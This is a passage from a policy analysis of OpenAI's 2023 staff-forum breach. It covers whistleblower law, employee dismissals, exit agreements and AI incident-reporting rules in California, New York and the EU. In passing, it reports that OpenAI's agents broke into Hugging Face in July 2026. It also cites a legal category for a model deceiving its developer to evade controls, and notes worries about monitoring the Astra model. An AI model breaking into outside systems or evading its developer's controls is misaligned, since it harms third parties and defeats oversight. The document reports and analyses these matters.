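Patel put the company's best argument to Aschenbrenner, which was that he had gone outside the chain of command. Executives have a fair complaint when an employee lobbies directors behind their backs. The directors hear one side, without knowing what the company has already fixed or what a remedy would cost. If every worried researcher did the same, the board would end up trying to manage the company based on employees' memos.

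But Aschenbrenner says he showed the memo to members of the leadership first, and took it to the board only after events had, in his view, made it urgent. OpenAI's board, unusually, controlled the company on behalf of a nonprofit whose mission was to make AGI benefit humanity. It could hardly judge whether executives were serving that mission if staff could tell it only what the executives approved. Helen Toner's later testimony that the directors were used to not being informed of things suggests that the official channel was not working well.

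Other employees wanted a better way to raise concerns. The open letter that Saunders signed came out on the same day as the podcast, and he attached it to his testimony. It asked AI companies to set up a way for staff to tell the board anonymously about their concerns over risk. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter withheld their names.

If OpenAI did warn Aschenbrenner simply for giving a security memo to directors, it was wrong. The board is part of the company and was entitled to the information. The company could still have had a legitimate complaint about how he went about it, as he admitted that he had annoyed people. Some former and current colleagues told Goldman that he was abrasive, and one was alarmed at how readily he annoyed his superiors. But being annoying is a poor reason for a formal warning when an employee is raising concerns about whether someone can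 steal the company's research.

### Was the document a leak?

Unlike the memo to the board, the brainstorming document was shared outside the company. Aschenbrenner says in his defence that colleagues shared safety ideas with outside researchers all the time, and that the sensitive parts had been removed. The line OpenAI objected to was also close to public knowledge. When the company announced the superalignment team in July 2023, it gave the team four years, until 2027, to solve its problem.

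A target date for solving a safety problem differs slightly from a forecast of when AGI will arrive, and a remark about not setting timelines for preparedness might have embarrassed the company. But it is hard to see how a competitor could have used the forecast or the remark. If this was the most sensitive line in the document, the leak did almost no harm.

A company can still forbid harmless leaks. It can't easily let each employee decide what is harmless, because some may judge badly. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI made a related point in June 2024, in a reply to the open letter that thezvi reproduces. He argued that AI companies had let their staff talk freely about the dangers of AI on the condition that they did not share confidential information, and that breaking this trust would put the arrangement at risk.

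That argument works only if employees know what they may share. If OpenAI's staff routinely sent drafts to outsiders and the company punished only the person who had annoyed its leaders, it was enforcing the rule selectively. Aschenbrenner says he has talked to a few dozen former colleagues and all of them found the dismissal "insane". They were presumably people who liked him, and nobody has published the policy he is supposed to have broken. Two people told Goldman they had heard Aschenbrenner reveal at a party how many AI chips OpenAI had. He and the man he was supposedly talking to both deny it, and Goldman reports that the alleged remark had nothing to do with the dismissal.

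The same question came up again in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that they had followed the company's working norms at the time.

On the published facts, Aschenbrenner's document was a leak only in the sense that an internal text went to outsiders, perhaps without permission. That was a weak reason to fire someone, which makes it easier to believe his claim that the earlier warning was the deciding factor.

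### What Aschenbrenner stood to gain

Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in telling this story. He released the interview together with *Situational Awareness*, his essay series on the future of AI, and used the interview to announce an investment firm that would bet on AGI arriving soon. The firm stood to benefit if AI secrets seemed valuable and he appeared to have recognized their value before others. Some former colleagues told Goldman that he launched the firm so quickly they wondered whether he had begun planning it while still at OpenAI.

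He has since gained ties to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. His fund's largest private investment was in Anthropic until Anthropic went public, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). The fund nearly collapsed in July 2026, when banks demanded more collateral for its borrowing. That month, *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that he was about to marry Avital Balwit, chief of staff to Anthropic's chief executive.

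These later ties can't have influenced a memo he wrote in 2023. Writing it brought him no obvious profit, and he says it led to a warning and later contributed to his dismissal. That is a good reason to think he meant what he wrote about OpenAI's security. There is more reason to be cautious about his account of how the company treated him, because he first gave it publicly while promoting a fund, and OpenAI, which could correct it, has its own reputation to protect.

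## What protects an AI company employee who reports a security failure?

If OpenAI did warn Aschenbrenner for sending directors a security memo, the warning was probably legal. California employers can discipline or fire people for almost any reason the law doesn't forbid, and whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Weak security is usually legal, and keeping the forum breach secret probably was too. An employee who thought the government or the public should know about the breach therefore had much less protection than one who reported fraud.

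Because the hacker had committed a crime, OpenAI's employees had more protection for reporting the theft than they may have realised, as long as they told the right person.

### Whom could an employee have told in May 2023?

An OpenAI engineer who heard about the theft at the April 2023 meeting and was still worried in May would have relied mainly on section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code for protection. It forbids employers to punish workers for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. The worker can report to a government or law enforcement agency, or to someone at the company with authority over the worker or the power to deal with the problem.

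Whether that helped depended on what the engineer reported. Hacking into the company's systems is a federal crime, but weak security or a failure to tell the public isn't a violation unless the engineer had reason to think a notification law applied, for example because staff had posted passport numbers in the forum.

California law can protect employees who report a crime committed by someone other than their employer. In 2015 a state appeals court upheld an award to a woman fired by a dental practice after she told the police that a colleague might have stolen her ring. By that reasoning, reporting to the FBI was the engineer's safest choice. Federal law also makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to interfere with someone's job in retaliation for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. That law applies to private companies, though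 prosecutors rarely use it against employers.

The engineer could have reported the break-in without describing the stolen research. If the FBI had needed some description, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 would have shielded the engineer from trade secret claims, since it covers people who tell an official in confidence about a suspected crime. So any of the few hundred people at the meeting could have called the FBI the next day with fairly good legal protection. Metz reported that the company didn't call, but nobody has said whether an employee did.

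Going to the board was legally riskier, even though the board is part of the company. An employee who writes to directors about a theft they already know of usually wants to criticise how the company handled it, and a memo asking for better security or a call to the FBI reports no new violation. OpenAI couldn't have argued that the directors' knowledge of the theft disqualified a report, because California's Supreme Court ruled on 22 May 2023, in a case about a bartender's unpaid wages, that section 1102.5 protects workers even if the person they tell already knows.

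California courts also let people sue over firings that offend public policy, but that probably wouldn't have helped either. In 1988 the same court rejected such a claim from a manager fired after warning his employer that his new boss was under FBI investigation for embezzlement, because the warning served only the employer's private interest. OpenAI could have made the same argument about a memo on protecting its own research.

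It is unclear whether section 1102.5 covers a report to a senator. The section refers to government agencies and to public bodies conducting an inquiry, and a single senator who isn't investigating anything may be neither. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees who report certain frauds to a member of Congress, but it mainly covers companies with publicly traded shares.

None of these laws protected an engineer who went to a reporter, even though the public learned of the breach only that way. OpenAI could have fired the engineer and perhaps sued for breach of confidentiality. The only real protection was anonymity, which Metz's two sources relied on.

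### OpenAI's exit agreements

The engineer could have resigned before speaking, but OpenAI's contracts made that expensive. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing the equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity he thought he was giving up was about 85% of his family's net worth.

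Sam Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the provision, and that he was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023, the same month that executives told staff about the theft. His signature makes it harder to blame the policy on others, though chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause.

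Within a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, released them from non-disparagement terms unless the obligation was mutual, and dropped those terms from its standard exit papers.

In May 2023 the agreements probably did little to deter current employees, most of whom seem to have learned of the terms only when they left. They did far more to silence former employees, who could otherwise have spoken most freely because they had the least to fear from their old bosses. Sherwood News noted in June 2024 that Kokotajlo's public criticism contained only one specific complaint, about a Microsoft product test, which Microsoft denied. The outlet suggested that the agreements might explain the lack of detail. If so, the agreements also helped OpenAI by making its critics look as if they had little to say.

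After the retreat, whistleblowers asked the SEC in July 2024 to investigate OpenAI's earlier non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). They alleged that the agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and to give up any reward for reporting a violation. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures.

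If the agreements said that, they probably broke an SEC rule against impeding people who want to report possible securities violations. The rule applies to private companies too. In September 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees waive whistleblower rewards. OpenAI appears to have faced no penalty after the complaint.

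The SEC might have been a useful place for the engineer to report the forum breach. Even a private company cannot legally mislead people who buy its shares, and venture capital firms were reportedly buying OpenAI shares in April 2023. What OpenAI told those buyers is not public, but if it said its secrets were safe, the engineer could have reported a possible fraud.

### What employees asked for in 2024

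On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", a line quoted in Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They also said that ordinary whistleblower protections were insufficient because they concentrate on illegal activity, while the law did not yet regulate many of the risks that worried them. VentureBeat reprinted the full letter, in which the signatories asked AI companies to:

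1. stop making or enforcing agreements that ban criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish critics;
2. create an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. let staff raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

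OpenAI had already agreed to most of the first request when the letter appeared. The second request would have helped the engineer most, because the independent organisation could have privately judged whether the executives were right to keep quiet about the theft.

The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide that the other channels have failed. The signatories limited it by agreeing that people should first use a good anonymous channel once one exists, though in 2024 they did not think one existed.

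That summer, the five senators who cited the forum breach asked OpenAI to describe its whistleblower channels "and to whom those channels report", in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published. This matters because a channel that ends with the executives is of little use to someone who objects to the executives' decision. In August, Senator Chuck Grassley asked for records of changes to the agreements and of employees' requests to disclose information, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan also wrote to Altman that month about protection for whistleblowers. In September, Saunders told the Senate that insiders needed legal protection and "a clear point of contact".

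OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline and in October 2024 published its policy on raising concerns. The policy forbids retaliation and confirms that employees can go to government agencies without the company's permission. Publishing it was an improvement because staff and outsiders can now hold the company to it. But the company still investigates itself, and the policy, like most of its kind, gives employees no general right to share internal information with reporters or outside safety groups.

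Management can also hear a concern and do nothing. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats described this exchange in a letter to Altman, citing *The New York Times*. Nobody has said that the company punished the two employees, so a rule against retaliation wouldn't have changed the outcome.

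### The same employee under newer rules

California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers that took effect in January 2026, protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate. The report must concern a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". Roughly, that means a risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

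An employee whose company retaliates can sue, ask the court for an immediate order and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and pass reports to their directors every quarter. Quarterly reports to directors would have been useful at OpenAI in 2023, as outsiders can't tell how much its directors knew at the time.

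SB 53 would still do little for the engineer. It doesn't cover most engineers' jobs, and a theft of staff discussions falls far below its threshold for catastrophe. The law does require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased model weights. A safety employee who thought a forum breach showed the company breaking those promises might be able to report it under the law. But the security requirement concerns weights, and the forum held at most algorithmic secrets.

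The European Union's whistleblower directive protects workers, contractors and job applicants who report breaches of certain EU laws. Since August 2026 those laws have included the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office has an online tool for anonymous reports. The directive goes further than American law in that it can protect someone who tells the public. The whistleblower must usually have reported to the authorities first and waited at least three months without adequate action, unless the danger is imminent or reporting to them would be risky or pointless. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason.

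The AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the physical infrastructure behind them, but this requirement may not cover a chat system. An engineer in San Francisco could report a security failure through the AI Office's tool, but would struggle to challenge a firing in California under European law. A colleague in OpenAI's Dublin office would have a much better chance of challenging a firing there.

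The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would best cover incidents like the forum breach. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect employees who report any security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, even if the lapse broke no law. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company who can investigate. An employee fired for reporting could complain to the Labor Department and later sue, and could win back the job and double the lost pay. No contract could waive these rights.

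Neither house of Congress appears to have passed the bill by early December 2026. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

The table shows how the engineer would fare under each set of rules when reporting a theft like the one in 2023.

| Person told | Law in May 2023 | SB 53 | EU rules, for staff in the EU | Federal bill, if passed |
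|---|---|---|---|---|
| The board | Only for reporting the hack or another violation | Only for safety staff, about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | Yes, if a listed EU law was broken | Yes |
| The FBI | Probably, for reporting the hack | Only for safety staff, about a catastrophic risk or a breach of SB 53 | No, because official reports go to European authorities | Yes |
| A senator | Unclear | Unclear | No | Yes |
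| A reporter | No | No | Sometimes, usually after a report to the authorities | No |

Employees gain another legal protection when their company goes public. Now that Anthropic must file reports with the SEC, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects its employees who report what they reasonably believe is deception of shareholders, such as hiding a break-in that investors would care about. OpenAI's employees would gain the same protection if its share offering goes ahead.

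### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Legal rights don't show how whistleblowers fare in practice. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases picked at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one kept by the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. The researchers spent between one and a half and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

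Employers or others retaliated against at least 17 of the 30 whistleblowers, and the evidence is unclear for three more. At least six lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats. Whistleblowing harmed the careers of roughly half. Before speaking out, at least 13 had feared retaliation and at least 12 had doubted that anyone would act on what they said. Beri and Baker therefore recommend a ban on retaliation, which officials would ideally enforce without waiting for a complaint.

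Only four of the 30 whistleblowers tried to stay anonymous, and two of them were later identified. Beri and Baker still recommend anonymous reporting. They attribute the low number to the choice of famous cases, since a named whistleblower makes a better story, and to the stress people were under when they decided. That is plausible, but it means the recommendation is based more on their reasoning than on the 30 cases.

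Anonymity would have protected the engineer unusually well in 2023, because everyone at the all-hands meeting knew the same basic facts. It gives much less protection when only, say, five people know the information being reported.

Money was a motive in eight cases, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. Beri and Baker recommend giving AI whistleblowers a share of any penalty. The SEC pays 10% to 30%, and they suggest that AI employees may need more because they risk such lucrative careers. They argue that false tips do little harm if officials can weed them out, but officials need staff to do that. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people.

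If OpenAI broke no law by keeping quiet, though, there was no penalty for the engineer to share. Rewards could help enforce a duty to report thefts, but only if the law imposes that duty.

The study has serious limits, most of which Beri and Baker acknowledge. Everyone in it succeeded in reporting something, so it can't directly show what would have persuaded people who stayed silent. The cases are few, famous and mostly American. Still, half of these whistleblowers went first to someone inside their organisation, while at least 25 of the 30 eventually went to someone outside it. An earlier study that the researchers cite found the same shift from internal to external reporting. A company that ignores or punishes an internal report may therefore make a leak more likely.

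### The dismissals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had been working with outsiders as part of their jobs, and both had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang managed programmes on the safety team, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

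Each described a different reason. Korbak said OpenAI told him that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said the call implied that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the reason given for Wang's firing was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for her work and could not get the IT department to remove that access.

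The three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups on 8 October. They wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material, and that the way OpenAI had handled and discussed the firings was making former colleagues afraid to speak. They urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in, and said they feared it would use their dismissal to cut METR off.

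OpenAI answered the next day that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The Associated Press quoted both remarks in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), published by ABC News. The company told NPR that each had broken policies more than once and that the violations went beyond work with an outside evaluator. It also said it was still committed to outside evaluators, and it shared an internal memo in which it "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

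OpenAI may well be right. An inquiry into one person's messages can easily turn up other people's offences, which would explain why the reasons differ. Constantin reports that the company checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, another safety organisation. An employer worried about leaks will naturally find that suspicious. But many careful people use the setting, especially in computer security, and it deletes messages that could have cleared the researchers.

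The way OpenAI explained itself is harder to defend. The company can't prove a leak in public without repeating the secret, so the lack of public detail means little. But it could have told each researcher in writing which message broke which rule, since they already knew what they had sent. The researchers say it didn't. If that's true, OpenAI is partly to blame for the suspicion that its reasons were pretexts.

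California's SB 53 probably wouldn't protect Korbak and Balesni. They seem to have had the sort of job the law covers, but METR and Redwood are not among the recipients it lists. *A Right to Warn* had asked for protection for staff who consult an independent organisation, but the law left that out.

### When is sharing with safety researchers a leak?

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 partly because of a document he had sent to outside researchers. He thought he had removed the sensitive material, as Balesni says he did in 2026. Both employees said such exchanges were normal at the company.

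The difference is who had approved the contact. Aschenbrenner says he chose his own reviewers, whereas OpenAI had invited METR and let researchers from METR and Redwood examine internal records about the Hugging Face break-in. If Korbak told METR something it needed for that work, that is very hard to call a leak. But if he or Balesni discussed an unreleased model with Greenblatt for other reasons, OpenAI's permission to share the incident records wouldn't have covered it.

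The sensible test is whether the company had agreed that this recipient could have this kind of information. An outside researcher's good intentions aren't enough, and neither is the employee's own editing. The test is fair only if the company writes its permissions down and applies them to everyone. OpenAI calls its policies clear but has not published the ones it says the three researchers broke. Staff who can't tell what they may share will probably stop talking to outside researchers altogether, including about things the company wants examined.

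The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a fireable offence. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, though no law requires him to make that promise. Nolan concluded more broadly from the firings that, for now, AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

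### The case for confidentiality

Companies do have good reasons to stop employees from deciding for themselves what to share. If the engineer had told a reporter in May 2023 how the hacker got in, and OpenAI hadn't yet fixed the weakness, the article could have helped another hacker. An ordinary engineer might not have known whether the fix was finished, or whether investigators were still watching for the intruder to return.

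A safety warning can also reveal a company's secrets. On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and worries about whether the company could still monitor the model. The article alerted the public to a possible safety problem, but it also gave rivals information about how one of the world's best models works. Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source. OpenAI had reason to be angry with the source, whoever it was, even if the worries were justified.

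Outside safety groups can be a weak point too. RAND advises protecting algorithmic secrets by letting each group see only what it needs, and every extra organisation with access gives spies another target. A small nonprofit probably can't defend its files as well as OpenAI can. A thief could also easily abuse a rule that excused anyone who claimed to be acting for safety.

These arguments support controlling technical details and choosing recipients carefully, but they don't justify leaving employees with nobody outside the company to tell. The legal scholar Sonia Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that trade secrecy already shields algorithms from scrutiny, and that protecting whistleblowers could partly make up for governments' reluctance to regulate. The Defend Trade Secrets Act offers a workable compromise. It lets an employee disclose even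 a real trade secret to an official, but only in confidence and only to report a suspected violation of the law. Congress could extend this protection to employees who report serious security failures that break no law.

Confidentiality is a particularly weak reason for hiding the fact that a theft happened. Metz's sources told him that a hacker had taken details of OpenAI's technology, but his article included no details that a competitor could have used.

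## Would AI laws passed since 2023 require a report of the same theft?

If a hacker stole the same discussions from OpenAI in December 2026, neither California's nor New York's new AI law would require the company to report it, and the European Union's rules probably wouldn't either. All three require companies to report some incidents, but mainly stolen model weights and models that hurt people, and the forum breach involved neither.

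To test each rule, suppose the facts are as Metz's sources gave them. A hacker, apparently a private individual, takes design discussions from a staff forum but gets no model weights or personal data, and there is no known injury.

This comparison has to assume today's OpenAI, because the company may have been too small in early 2023 for the state laws to apply. Both laws define a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of that. The fines for failing to report apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, and OpenAI reportedly took in less than $30 million in 2022. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, which GPT-4 would have passed.

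### California

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), took effect in January 2026. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them, if this "results in death or bodily injury";
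- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Only the first is about theft, and the forum breach meets neither of its requirements, because the hacker took no weights and hurt nobody. The law defines a model weight as a numerical parameter adjusted through training, so a training recipe or a list of failed experiments doesn't count as one. SB 53 mentions trade secrets several times, but only as a reason to keep information confidential.

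Under the injury condition, if a thief copied the weights of OpenAI's best model, the company would not have to tell California until the theft had hurt someone. OpenAI would also have to find out that its stolen copy caused the injury, which could be very hard if the thief ran the model in private. The law has a shorter deadline of 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it wouldn't apply before someone was hurt, because until then a theft of weights isn't a critical safety incident.

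Earlier versions of the bill were broader. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), amendments meant to address opposition limited some categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits. The whistleblower part of the final law still has a wider definition, which covers a theft of weights that causes loss of property, including intangible property. Stolen weights could well meet that test, but the definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, not what the company must report.

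If OpenAI promised in its published safety framework to report thefts of research, breaking that promise would violate SB 53, though the law doesn't require such a promise. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about following the framework, but a company doesn't break this rule by staying silent about a theft.

The legislature exempted reports to the state from California's public records law because publishing them could threaten public safety or "compromise the response to an incident". From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary without names. Officials have a reason to leave out details, because so few companies train models this large that readers might use them to identify a company. Even if SB 53 had covered the forum breach, the public might have learned only that a company had lost some research.

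### New York

The governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), moved the start date to 1 January 2027, so the Act would not require a report of a theft in December 2026.

New York's law wouldn't require a report of the same theft either. It copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word, including the condition that a theft of weights must lead to death or injury. The main difference is the deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or has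 enough facts to reasonably believe so. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also regulates banks and insurers.

Before the amendment, New York's definition didn't require an injury. The State Senate's earlier text made a theft of weights reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", which would have covered a serious theft on the day the company discovered it. It still wouldn't have covered the forum breach, because it was also limited to weights.

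New York may find it easier than California to widen its rules later. Its new office can make regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could try to add thefts of algorithmic secrets. A company would surely object that the office can't rewrite a definition the legislature just narrowed. California's yearly review of its law's definitions covers who counts as a frontier developer, but not what counts as an incident.

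### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. The duty took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it. Reports go to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

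The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The forum breach would not meet this definition even if stolen research counted as harm to property, because a staff forum is not an AI system and nobody has suggested that an AI system malfunctioned in the breach.

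The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is broader. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. According to CSET, regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the Act. The code sets deadlines for a first report: two days for disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The company must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025).

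The EU's code gives the copying of model weights, by a person or by the model itself, as an example of a serious cybersecurity breach, and such a breach doesn't have to injure anyone. Of these three sets of rules, the EU's is therefore the only one that would probably require a company to report stolen weights before the theft hurts somebody.

OpenAI's lawyers could comfortably advise the company that it had nothing to report under the code. The code deals with incidents in which the company's model was involved, and the five days start when the company learns of that involvement. As far as anyone knows, no model played any part in the forum breach. It can still be argued that the code covers the breach, because copied weights are only an example and a break-in at a frontier developer's research forum could be a serious cybersecurity breach in the ordinary sense of the words.

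The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act, but not for breaking the code. A company that didn't send a report only the code calls for could argue that it had broken no law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025; fines since August 2026 |
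| Stolen material covered | Weights only | Weights only | Weights; other material only if the breach involves the model |
| Injury needed for a theft to count? | Yes | Yes | Not under the code |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
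| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Do reports become public? | No; yearly anonymous summary from 2027 | No; yearly anonymous summary from 2028 | No duty to publish them |

### Changing the facts

The next table changes one fact at a time and shows which duties would then apply to OpenAI, which is still a private company. The New York column assumes that the theft happens after 1 January 2027.

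| What happened | California | New York | EU AI rules | Older general laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forum breach as reported | No | No | Probably not | Probably none |
| The hacker also copied weights, with no injury | No | No | Probably, within 5 days | Probably none |
| The hacker copied weights, and someone was hurt as a result | Yes, within 15 days | Yes, within 72 hours | Yes | Probably none |
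| The hacker worked for a foreign state | No | No | Probably not | Probably none |
| The hacker also took customer data | No | No | Probably not | State breach laws or the GDPR, depending on the data |

Under these AI laws, the duty to report a theft doesn't depend on who the hacker worked for, though OpenAI's executives reportedly thought this mattered a great deal. Even if the same hacker had been a Chinese intelligence officer, these laws would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone. At a publicly traded company, that discovery could even delay disclosure, because the SEC rule has a national security exception.

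Apart from stolen weights, stolen customer data would change the reporting duty most, but only because of older privacy laws. Those laws would require the company to tell the affected customers, and perhaps a regulator, about the customers' data, but not about the stolen research.

The answers would also change for Anthropic, because the SEC's incident rule now applies to it and could cover a theft of research. The SEC's rule is a general one written to protect shareholders, but it covers algorithmic secrets stolen from a listed frontier developer better than any of the AI laws do.

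### Would the fines matter?

In the earlier worked example, announcing a theft costs $50 million, while silence costs $20 million on average, from a 0.2 chance of losing $100 million. Suppose a reporting law covered the theft and carried California's maximum fine. Silence would then cost

0.2 × ($100 million + $1 million) = $20.2 million.

The fine adds $200,000 to the expected cost of staying silent, but it would have to add $30 million to change the decision. New York's $3 million fine for a repeated violation would raise that expected cost to only $20.6 million.

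The EU's maximum fine is much larger. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, it is $300 million. That raises the expected cost of not reporting to $80 million, so the company does better to report.

This probably makes the state laws look weaker than they are. Big companies usually comply with clear reporting duties even when the fine is small, because hiding a violation looks much worse than hiding something embarrassing and can lead to other investigations. But a $1 million fine won't deter a company that is looking for a reason to decide that an incident doesn't meet the definition.

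### What the US government can ask

No federal AI law requires companies to report thefts. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, came closest. It used the Defense Production Act to make companies report to the Commerce Department if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. They had to describe how they protected their training runs and weights, say who held the weights, and share the results of safety tests.

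The order didn't require companies to report break-ins. But the first reports were due in late January 2024, nine months after OpenAI's staff meeting, and OpenAI would have found it awkward to describe its defences without mentioning that a hacker had recently got past some of them. Officials could also have asked about the breach. Nobody has published what OpenAI told them. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) described it as "since-rescinded" that June. A Commerce Department proposal to collect such reports every quarter never took effect.

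The current administration relies on a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

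Those deadlines concern auditors and controls, not reporting thefts. An auditor who examined a company's security records would still probably find a break-in like the one in 2023. That would make exposure more likely only if the auditor could tell someone outside the company, since OpenAI's management and board already knew about the forum breach in 2023.

The Federal Trade Commission can compel companies to answer questions without a new AI law, because it already has the power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation, and it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Axios reported later that month that the agency had demanded testimony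 from Anthropic executives and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

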